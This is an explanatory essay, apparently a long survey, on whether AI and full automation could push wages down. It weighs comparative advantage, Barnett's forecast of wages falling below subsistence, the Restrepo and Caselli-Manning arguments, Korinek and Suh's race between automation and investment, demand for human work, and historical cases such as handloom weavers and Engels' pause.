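An article published by Econlib in May 2026 argues that physics may limit how far the cost of AI can fall. The gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, from which the article infers that density could improve 140-fold. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell by more than that, 280-fold, between 2022 and 2024. But the calculation compares the spacing between gates with the width of a single gate. It also counts shrinkage in only one direction, and shrinking components 140-fold in both directions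 would fit about 20,000 times as many on a flat chip. Smaller transistors also could not explain most of a 280-fold saving in two years, so better software could presumably keep lowering costs after transistors stop shrinking.

### Gains from trade set no minimum wage

A wage of 4 reports an hour may not be enough to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. Two parties gain by specialising and trading, and someone willing to work for nothing can always find a job, but neither fact guarantees a wage that buys enough food.

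In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind makes the same concession, even though he expects some work to remain. He points out that economists' models of automation have the same mathematical form as Ricardo's model of trade, with machines and workers in place of the two countries. The models can show that people will have tasks to do, but not that those tasks will pay a living wage.

Dillon notes in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* that about a billion people in Africa, 78% of the population, can't afford a healthy diet. They too have a comparative advantage in something, so being able to trade with richer people doesn't guarantee a decent income. This doesn't show that trade made them poor, and many of them would earn far more with better equipment or in another country.

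Tabarrok, another blogger, offered a more hopeful precedent in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport have brought millions of more capable people into the average worker's labour market. Low-skilled workers specialised, and their incomes rose. But a month later, in *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) wrote that wages had risen mostly because technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers, and that comparative advantage mattered less.

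### The cost of working with people

In the worked case, dividing work between people and servers uses no resources. In practice, somebody has to assign the visits, pass on information and correct mistakes. Suppose servers do this, and it takes 6 minutes of server time for each hour a person works. The person then saves 18 minutes of server time instead of 24, and the wage falls from 4 reports to 3. The wage would be zero if supervision took 24 minutes, and if it took longer, nobody would want people's help even for free.

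A commenter on *Will we ever run out of new jobs* argues that if AI's lead grew large enough, costs such as supervision could exceed the gains from trade. If a server could write 100 reports or make 100 visits an hour, a person's 4 visits would save it only 2.4 minutes, so 6 minutes of supervision would no longer be worthwhile. People would keep their jobs only if the time needed to supervise them fell about as fast as the time the server needed to do the work itself. That might happen, because a faster server could presumably also supervise faster.

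When people supervise machines, avoiding handoffs can already matter more than dividing work by comparative advantage. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. A person has to check what AI produces, but if AI does several steps in a row, only the last result needs checking.

A hypothetical job has three steps, and each check of AI's work takes a person 10 minutes. AI always gets the first and last steps right but gets the middle one right only half the time. A person can do the middle step in 8 minutes. If the middle step were the whole job, the person should do it, because AI would need two attempts on average and therefore 20 minutes of checking. But in the three-step job, giving the middle step to the person takes 28 minutes of human time: 10 to check the first step, 8 to do the middle one and 10 to check the last.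 If AI does all three steps, each attempt needs only one check at the end, so the average of two attempts takes 20 minutes of human time. The middle step therefore goes to AI, although the person is better placed to do it.

Demirer and colleagues combined lists of work tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's AI. They found that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. This fits the model, but it may also be because neighbouring steps resemble each other in ways the data don't capture.

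People could be employed to check machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a role for them as verifiers of last resort, because a company can be liable for mistakes that nobody catches. But the paper calls this advantage provisional, since AI may learn to check and simulate the physical world for itself.

### How wages could fall in absolute terms

Barnett's own argument for falling wages uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × L^a × K^b. Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is productivity. The exponents a and b are less than 1, so each extra unit of labour or capital adds less than the one before. The wage is the marginal product of labour, a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

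If machines are perfect substitutes for people, running more of them has the same effect as increasing the labour supply, L. Suppose a is 0.6 and machines make L ten times as large while capital and productivity stay the same. The wage then falls to 10^(−0.4), or about 40%, of its original level. Barnett thinks something like this could happen in the short term, because compute may be much easier to expand than other kinds of capital. Doubling the American railway network, for example, would take an enormous effort.

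But machines could also build railways, so capital would not stay fixed for long. If labour and capital both grow tenfold and nothing else is scarce, the wage returns to its original level. Barnett therefore adds land, which stands for anything essential that investment can't increase. If 5% of income goes to land, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital multiplies the wage by 10^(−0.05), a fall of about 11%, which a 12% rise in productivity would offset.

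The problem looks small under Barnett's formula, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution σ between land and everything else is 1. That assumption keeps land's share of income at 5% however scarce land becomes. Barnett doesn't estimate σ, and the result is very sensitive to it. The table compares his assumption with a σ of 0.5, which would make land harder to replace with other inputs.

| Growth in labour and capital | Wage change if σ is 1 | Productivity rise needed to offset it | Wage change if σ is 0.5 | Productivity rise needed to offset it |
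|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | −11% | 12% | −52% | 110% |
| 100 times | −21% | 26% | −97% | 3,400% |

The 11% fall in the wage understates the loss for people who have to pay for land, directly or through the price of food and housing. Output grows almost ninefold in that case, and land still gets 5% of it, so the rent on each acre also rises almost ninefold. A day's pay then rents only a tenth as much land as before. The 12% rise in productivity brings the wage back to its old level, but it also raises rents by 12%, so a day's pay still rents only a tenth as much land. To offset the higher rents, inventions would have to save land in particular, for instance by growing the same food on fewer acres.

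Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for many years, possibly long after full automation, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, adding more machines would push wages down again.

In farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, population growth also pushed wages down, but only to subsistence level. When wages fell lower, people died, and the shortage of workers raised pay again. Machines would remove this floor, because their owners could keep adding them as long as each one earned more than its energy and upkeep cost, which might be much less than a person needs to survive.

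In January 2025, Barnett guessed there was about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. Barnett took into account laws that protect human workers and customers' preference for dealing with people. The guesses cover only wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards because people could also live on investments, government payments or charity.

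### Why total wages might not fall

Improvements in machines can lower wages even when no resource such as land is scarce, but only to a point. Suppose better robots allow each server in the worked case to make 40 visits an hour instead of 10. A visit then sells for a quarter of a report, so a person who makes 4 visits earns 1 report instead of 4. Measured in pairs, the wage falls from 2 to 0.8, which is what people earned when there were no servers. It can't fall further, because a person can produce 0.8 pairs an hour alone by writing for 48 minutes and visiting for 12.

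Restrepo generalises this reasoning to prove that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AI level. He imagines moving a small, representative group of workers into a "no-AGI zone", where they work exactly as people did before AI. With constant returns to scale, the group produces as much per person there as the old economy paid in wages. The rest of the economy loses the group's marginal product, which equals their current wages. But a competitive economy already uses its workers in the most productive way, so the move can't raise total output. The group must therefore already earn at least as much outside the zone as it could produce inside.

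The proof works even if nobody lives in the zone, but it requires that people could live there without needing anything that machines also use. If the zone needs farmland, its residents have to pay what data centre operators would pay for the same land, and they may not be able to afford their old way of life.

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion from the return on capital. Suppose a bakery makes 100 loaves a day. Its owners need 40 to cover wear and a normal return, and the workers get the other 60. A new kind of oven raises output to 120 loaves at no extra cost. If the owners kept the extra 20, investors would build rival bakeries and compete for the workers until the return on ovens was back to normal and the workers got 80. In the simplest version of the model, total wages are output minus materials and the normal cost of capital, so any technology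 that raises output from the same inputs must raise wages.

Caselli and Manning show that, in a model with several kinds of workers and goods, new technology must raise the real wage of at least one group. The average wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data suggest they have been getting cheaper. If workers can move freely between occupations, every group gains. The published version, *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), makes the slightly more cautious claim that wages are unlikely to fall for everyone.

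Several of their assumptions may fail under full automation. They hold the interest rate constant, but in most standard models it rises when the economy grows faster, and owners of capital would then take more of the gain. They also assume perfect competition, but wages could fall if new technology let companies raise their profit margins.

Workers gain in these models because labour is the one thing that investors can't produce more of. If investors could build robots identical to people, Caselli and Manning find that wages would eventually fall to zero, and so would all prices. They call this total abundance and admit that their method, which compares economies after they have fully adjusted, isn't suited to it. The method can't show what a wage would buy when wages and prices are both zero. Restrepo avoids the problem because compute in his model is always finite and therefore always worth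 something.

Tabarrok's main reply to Barnett is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. They would be perfect substitutes only if AI were better than people by the same factor at every task. If AI does the work of 1,000 programmers but only 2 economists, people can specialise in economics. He notes that even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of just under 2. He argues that when substitution is imperfect, more AI always allows each person to produce more.

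The worked case suggests that this effect eventually stops. A server does the work of 10 people at writing reports but only 2.5 at making visits, so servers and people aren't perfect substitutes in Tabarrok's sense. Yet the wage stops rising as soon as servers do both jobs. Tabarrok also concedes that people who produce more needn't earn more, because the price of what they make could fall faster than their output rises.

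Tabarrok's point about capital is stronger. A large increase in AI workers would make factories and equipment more profitable, so investors would build more of them until wages recovered. This addresses Barnett's short-term case, in which capital stays fixed and wages fall by 60%, although Tabarrok accepts that the recovery might take a long time. It doesn't address the case in which land is fixed, because investment can't produce more land. In that case Tabarrok relies on technological progress, as Barnett does for the near future. They disagree mainly about whether progress can outweigh scarcity indefinitely.

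### Resources that people and machines both need

The hopeful results all leave out fixed resources other than labour, as their authors acknowledge. Caselli and Manning note, for example, that the owners of a rare earth needed to make robots could receive all the benefits of new technology. Smith's argument similarly requires that AI cannot take the energy and land that people live on. Barnett's long-run forecast, by contrast, would fail if machines never ran short of anything that people also need.

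Restrepo replies that people own land as well as their labour, and that even if wages fell, wages and income from land together would still rise. In the case where 5% of income goes to land and wages fall by 11%, somebody who used to earn $60,000 from work and $5,000 from land would now earn about $53,500 from work and $44,600 from land. Their total would rise from $65,000 to about $98,000, without counting any income from machines. A tenant would have only the $53,500 and would pay almost nine times as much rent on the land.

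In the emails with Newman, Smith suggested one remedy that would protect wages and another that would make people less dependent on them. The government could limit the electricity that data centres use, which would stop them from bidding up the price of energy but would also lose whatever the machines could have produced with it. Or it could nationalise natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone through a fund like Alaska's, so tenants would receive a share of the higher rents as well as paying them.

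## Whether growth raises pay for the work that remains

The cost of a machine can cap pay only for jobs the machine can do. If some essential work still needs people, cheap machines make everything else plentiful and that work relatively scarce, so its pay can rise as output grows. This argument assumes that there remains at least one essential task that machines can't do at any price.

Something similar happened in farming. In 1900, about 40% of American workers farmed. Machines then made food cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and fewer than 2% farm today, as the economist Imas recounts in *What will be scarce?*. Economists call part of this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. A nurse can look after roughly as many patients as fifty years ago, while a farmer produces far more food. Hospitals still have to raise nurses' pay, because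 otherwise nurses would leave for jobs where productivity has grown. Nursing therefore gets more expensive compared with food, although the work has hardly changed.

### When machines take over one of two tasks

Suppose a town's 100 workers produce medical treatments, which require testing and nursing. Each worker can do one unit of either task in an hour. With T units of testing and N units of nursing, the town produces 2TN ÷ (T + N) treatments. This formula makes the tasks gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, so extra tests can make up for missing nursing, but each one makes up for less than the last. Then the town gets machines that test as fast as a person.

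| Machines | What they can do | Treatments an hour | Hourly wage, in treatments | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | Test | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 300 | Test | 150 | 1.13 | 75% |
| 900 | Test | 180 | 1.62 | 90% |
| 9,900 | Test | 198 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 900 | Test and nurse | 500 | 0.5 | 10% |

Once the town has 100 machines, everybody can work as a nurse. As it adds more machines, the price of a test falls faster than the number of tests grows. With 900 machines, the town does nine times as many tests as with 100, but each test sells for one twenty-fifth of the price. Nurses' pay more than triples, even though they work no faster.

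The same scarcity limits growth. However many machines the town buys, it can't produce more than 200 treatments an hour, and the wage can't exceed 2 treatments. If machines could nurse as well, output would almost triple and the wage would fall back to where it started. If σ were 2, so that tests could easily replace nursing, 900 testing machines would still double the wage to 1 treatment, but the labour share would fall to 25%.

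### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), with many tasks instead of two. They found that tasks which still need people can hold growth down, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. Explosive growth means the growth rate keeps rising until the equations give an infinite income at some finite date. Incomes can't be infinite, so the model must break down before then.

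Charles Jones, one of the three, has since quantified the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The paper calls the tasks in such an economy weak links, because total output can't outgrow the scarcest of them. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP suddenly became free and unlimited, output would be multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ).

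Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with a σ of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Work that people could do remotely at a computer might account for a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise GDP by about 19% with a σ of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple GDP with a σ of 0.75.

Pay would change by much more than the 19%. Free work earns nothing, so the other two thirds of the economy would receive all the income. If the amount of that other work stayed the same, an electrician would earn 78% more. But the office workers would lose all their earnings, and if none of them found other jobs, total wages would fall by 11%. If they retrained as electricians, they would share the gain and push electricians' pay back down.

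History gives the argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has still grown by about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in American business would not have happened. With a σ of 0.1, the estimate is 57%. They measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in which years, a method they call heroic.

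In their simulations of the future, AI helps find new ideas, which improve the machines. If machines keep improving at their past pace, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. The figure was 19% in an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution (2026) reprinted in February. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

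Labour's share of income depends on that exception. If people must always do 3% of tasks, they eventually receive all the income, but growth slows to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, capital receives all the income. If the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at about 36%. With machines improving at their past pace, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for 75 years, so good growth figures during that time would be little help in predicting where wages are heading.

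A job can also contain weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and their numbers and pay have risen, whereas a self-driving car can do an Uber driver's whole job. Automating 75% of a job's tasks may raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the weak links will soon no longer be human. It forecasts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy would then limit growth. The robot forecast is far more aggressive than Jones and Tonetti's and may well prove wrong, but the objection doesn't depend on the date. Weak links earn high returns whether they are nurses or power stations, so growth raises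 wages only while labour is the weak link.

### A low forecast for the next decade

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Using Hulten's theorem, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each, and estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his corresponding estimate for GDP growth at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

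The result depends heavily on how many tasks he counts. OODA Loop's *A new look at the economics of AI* reports that he assumed AI could profitably do only about 5% of tasks within ten years, which implies an average saving of about 13% on those tasks. If AI instead did 20% of tasks at half the cost, the same multiplication would give 10%. In 2024, Aghion and Bunel questioned his choice of data and, according to Jones and Tonetti, estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, roughly ten times his figure.

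Two years later, the effects on the whole economy still look small. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call them disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and blame slow adoption and the time companies need to reorganise, during which productivity can fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* likewise expects any lasting effect to take years to show up in output or productivity data. The record so far fits Acemoglu's forecast, but it would also fit a large effect that arrives late.

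His assumptions about AI look less accurate now. Translating Bun by machine, for instance, cost almost 80% less than using engineers would have, although that job was unusually suitable. In any case, the estimate covers one decade in which people still do nearly all the work, so we can't use it to predict wages under full automation.

### The race between automation and investment

Pay can collapse even if some essential work always needs people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing they require. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as technology improves. All tasks are gross complements, as testing and nursing were.

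One of their examples has ten machines for every worker, each machine as productive as a person, and a σ of only 0.2. Their formulas give these results as machines learn to do more tasks, with output and the wage both starting at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
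| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first automation raises wages steeply. Machines are plentiful, so using them for another task adds a lot of output, and people can concentrate on the tasks that are left. But workers whose tasks are automated have to move into those remaining tasks, which become crowded. Once machines can do more than 82% of tasks, the crowding lowers wages by more than the extra output raises them. At 91%, there is as much labor for each remaining task as there is machine capacity for each automated one, so an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine. The wage is then 85% below its peak, even though no machine can do the last 9% of tasks. An economist looking at wage growth up to the 80% mark would see no sign of this fall.

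More machines would postpone the collapse. Labour stays scarce as long as there are more than Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) machines for each worker, where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. This threshold is about 10 machines per worker when Φ is 91%, and 99 when Φ is 99%. It doesn't depend on σ, so even work that is very hard to replace loses its premium if too many people do it.

Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, while investment builds the machines that make those tasks scarce again. With Korinek and Suh's main settings, the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Wages grow by 2% a year if automation removes 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Their growth peaks at 18% a year if it removes 9%, and drops to 6% if it removes 15%. If it removes more than 18%, wages fall to what a machine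 earns and stay there. These figures depend on the generous assumption that machines able to do everything would return 50% a year before wear. Lower returns would slow investment, and automation would outpace it sooner.

The simulations all begin with machines doing 61% of tasks and labour receiving 66% of income.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by about 2% a year, nearly as fast as output |
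| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| Business as usual with a fixed resource | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Peak after about 10 years, lose their premium after 25 |

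In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages do not grow at all. No amount of saving prevents this once machines can do every task. The scenario with a bout of automation is better for workers because investment eventually catches up, but they would have to live through the years before it does. In the last scenario, 10% of income goes to a resource such as minerals. This slows investment so much that automation always outpaces it in the end, even though some tasks always need people. The scarce land in Barnett's argument has a similar effect.

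Korinek and Suh also relax several assumptions. If machines can do research, technology improves so quickly that wages rise again even after labour has lost its premium, much as in Restrepo's version with automated science. If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else is paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead. If newly automated tasks need special equipment such as AI chips, wages fall and then recover as the equipment accumulates, much as displaced workers' pay can recover in Restrepo's gradual transition.

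A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts slowing automation after 14 years. Wages then keep rising exponentially, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

Society might reserve some jobs for people even without a central plan to do so. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and give priests and judges as examples. Enough such jobs would keep labour scarce even when machines could technically do everything. The cost of a machine doesn't cap pay in these jobs, because the customer wants a person. Korinek and Suh are not sure the preference would last, since people may come to think it unfair to leave verdicts to error-prone judges, or may be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

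Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects demand of this kind to support a large part of the economy. He calls this part the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. These fields employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Some of their work doesn't need a person, but Imas argues that a doctor could hand all the paperwork to machines and still earn a living from talking to patients. He also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and hired more baristas.

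Richer people do spend more on such things. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) that rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and services, and changes in relative prices the rest. If AI makes people richer, they may spend a larger share of their money on human company, even if machines get no cheaper compared with people.

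Experiments on what buyers will pay extra for are less reassuring. Imas and Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't buy it. The product was identical, so they were paying extra for exclusivity rather than human work, and a house with a rare view could satisfy the same desire without employing anyone.

In an experiment by Imas and Mandel, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made art print, but only 21% to that of a print made with AI. Imas described the results slightly differently in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel. He said that the number of copies made no difference to the price of AI prints, but that the price of the human-made print dropped a lot when there were 500 copies, because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. This suggests that a human maker adds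 the most value when the work is personal, which is promising for nurses and tutors, whose attention nobody can copy, but less so for people who would make handmade goods in quantity.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, doubts that the spending habits of today's rich are a good guide to how people will spend in the future. In the interview, he imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia, who might have predicted that people would spend everything on singers once they had all the horses, yurts and yogurt they could want. But people invented other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, yet the share we spend on human performers is still close to zero.

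Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because care and teaching are much larger fields. That seems fair, but people also had to make the new goods of the past. Trammell notes that workers still receive about half of the income from American computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain. Under full automation, new goods could require no workers at any stage of production.

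If the economy became very large, spending a small share of income on human work might be enough to keep total wages at their present level. Wages are now about 60% of national income. If output grew tenfold, the share needed would be only 6%. If output grew by just 19%, as in the calculation with free office work, it would be 50%. If people spent only 0.1% of income on human work, output would have to grow 600-fold. Money that owners reinvest in machines doesn't count towards these shares, because it employs no one.

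Workers can't create this demand by hiring each other, because they also buy machine-made goods, and that money goes to the machines' owners. Suppose everyone spends a tenth of their income on human work, and the owners have $900 to spend. Workers then earn $100, a tenth of the $1,000 the two groups spend. If the owners spent nothing on human work, workers would earn nothing in the long run, even if they kept spending a tenth of their own income on it. Pay in the relational sector therefore depends on how much machine income reaches people who want to spend it there. Imas says the argument works best for rich countries and is more worrying for poorer ones, which have grown by making standard goods for export.

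No one yet knows how much people would pay to keep a human in most jobs. Imas told Patel that economists should ask buyers to compare a fully automated service with one in which a person still does a single step, such as delivering a diagnosis. Patel pointed out that this survey can't cover goods that don't exist yet, like a drug developed and made entirely by AI, and people may want to spend their money on those instead.

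## What two centuries of automation show

People have predicted for two hundred years that machines would put most workers out of a job, and so far they have been wrong. Machines took over most of the work that people did in 1800, yet employment and real wages rose, because people moved into other work. According to the argument from history, AI is another machine of the same kind, so employment and wages should rise again.

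Machines have displaced people on a large scale. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the monopoly that ran the American telephone network, introduced mechanical switches one city at a time. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the number of telephone operators in each city fell by 50% to 80% within a decade. Wages still rose over the two centuries as a whole, though some workers lost badly and never recovered. Predicting that wages will keep rising is doubtful, because it assumes that whenever machines take over one kind of work, there will be enough other work that people do better or more cheaply.

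### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists often dismiss fears about automation as the lump-of-labour fallacy, which the British economist David Schloss named in 1891. It is the belief that "a fixed amount of work exists", so that every hour a machine works is an hour taken from a person.

Suppose self-driving cars put a town's taxi drivers out of work. Passengers pay less for rides and spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. The drivers also look for work, which pushes wages down until hiring them is profitable. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, accept this reasoning but point out that, like comparative advantage, it guarantees jobs but not a living wage. They imagine an economy in which somebody has to switch on the machines every morning. Human labour is then essential, yet once a few people have that job, another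 worker may add less to output than it costs to keep a person alive.

Autor and colleagues find another gap in the usual defence of Schloss, which is that higher productivity makes people richer and their wants have no limit, so there will always be more demand for labour. But people can choose to satisfy those wants with machines, and demand for labour grows as fast as output only if the labour share stays the same. If output doubles while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%, total wages don't rise.

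### Ricardo and the weavers

David Ricardo, whose theory of trade underlies the argument from comparative advantage, at first thought that machinery helped workers. He reasoned that because people's wants have no limit, workers displaced from one trade would find jobs in another at the same wage, and goods would be cheaper. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* in which he called the replacement of people by machines "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

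He traced his mistake to the belief that a society's gross income rises whenever its net income does. Net income is what owners receive as profit and rent, while gross income is everything the society produces, including what it pays its workers. A hypothetical farm shows how net income can rise while gross income falls. A farmer pays 100 workers 10 sacks of grain each a year. They grow 1,100 sacks, of which he keeps 100 as profit and sets aside 1,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. The other 50 grow only 550 sacks, so after taking his usual 100 he has 450 left, enough to hire 45 people. If those 45 and the machine then produce 600 sacks a year, his profit rises to 150, even though the farm's output has almost halved and 55 people have lost their jobs.

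The farmer could save his extra profit and gradually hire more people. Some historians think Ricardo expected this in the long run, as *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) acknowledges. But in an 1821 letter he wrote that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Restrepo's model suggests that employers would still hire people, but pay them no more than a machine would cost.

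In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior accepted Ricardo's case and argued that a machine can also lower wages if it uses up more of the things workers consume than it produces. Noah Smith has much the same worry about data centres and energy.

Acemoglu and Johnson think that events in the cotton industry changed Ricardo's mind, because he had already heard and rejected the theoretical argument in 1817. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300. Many spinners lost their work, but weavers still had to turn all the cheap yarn into cloth by hand. The years from 1780 to 1800 were a golden age for weavers, and many former spinners joined the trade.

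Then factories began to adopt power looms. The real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and over a few decades several hundred thousand of them lost their trade to a smaller number of worse-paid factory workers. Both sides can therefore cite cotton as a precedent, because weavers gained from automation while weaving was the bottleneck in making cloth, and lost once machines could weave too.

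Acemoglu and Johnson add that technology wasn't the only cause. British workers could not legally bargain together, and fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832. New kinds of work that might have raised pay became widespread only after about 1850, too late to help a weaver who was 30 in 1810.

### Engels' pause

Researchers disagree about whether the same thing happened to British workers in general. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in the 1840s. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

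Allen explains both halves with the same model. New machines raised the return on capital from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Profits were the main source of savings, so it took decades to build enough factories and railways to make full use of the new inventions. Once investment caught up, wages grew along with productivity. This resembles Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment, but an important difference is that Britain still needed people to run the machines.

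Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause was much smaller. In newer data, output per worker grew by 38%, and there are several competing estimates of pay. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used the earnings of people hired by the year, because historians don't know how many days a year day labourers worked. The historian Gregory Clark argues that workers gained more than anybody else. Crafts prefers Charles Feinstein's older pay data, combined with Allen's figures for the cost of living.

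| Britain, 1780–1840 | Estimate | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker | Crafts | 38% |
| Real earnings | Feinstein | 12% |
| Real earnings | Feinstein, with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real earnings | Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real earnings | Clark | 46.5% |

The two sides also disagree about the labour share. In Allen's figures it falls from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while in Crafts's it rises to 60%. The main reason is that they adjust wages for different prices. Suppose a weaver's pay in shillings and the price of bread stay the same, but the price of cloth halves. The weaver can buy no more bread than before, but his employer must now sell twice as much cloth to pay him. The price of bread matters for his standard of living, but the labour share depends on the price of what workers produce. British exports such as cotton cloth became much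 cheaper in these years, so the two adjustments give very different results. Crafts finds that profits took a growing share of income, but at the expense of landowners.

Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly too, at a little under 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770. Meanwhile, the population grew more than twice as fast as the economy could previously have supported without wages falling. If that is right, the Industrial Revolution is a less frightening precedent than Allen's figures suggest, but also a less useful one, because change was too slow to show how income would be divided if machines took over most work within a few decades.

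### Displacement and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers the most influential explanation of why people kept finding well-paid work despite automation. Automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over people's tasks, and a productivity effect, because cheaper production makes society richer and raises demand for the remaining tasks. These two effects alone would leave people with fewer and fewer tasks and a falling share of income. A reinstatement effect restored labour's position, as new tasks emerged in which people had the advantage, such as repairing machines or, later, writing software.

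In the simplest version, all tasks lie on a line of length 1 that ends at point N. Machines do the tasks up to point I, and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the labour share is N − I. With N at 1 and I at 0.4, labour receives 60% of income. If machines become able to do more tasks and I moves to 0.5, labour's share falls to 50%. If inventors then create new tasks for people and N moves to 1.1, the oldest tasks drop off the other end of the line and labour's share returns to 60%.

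The productivity effect depends on how much money a machine saves. Suppose a company pays 100 people $20 an hour each to answer its phones. If it replaces each person with a machine that costs $19 an hour, it saves $100 an hour, enough to employ 5 people elsewhere at the same wage. If each machine costs $2 an hour, it saves $1,800, enough to employ 90. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly productive machines than about "so-so technologies" that are just good enough to replace people, such as automated customer service. But the savings create jobs only if somebody spends them on human work.

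Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still rose, because the economy shifted towards industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

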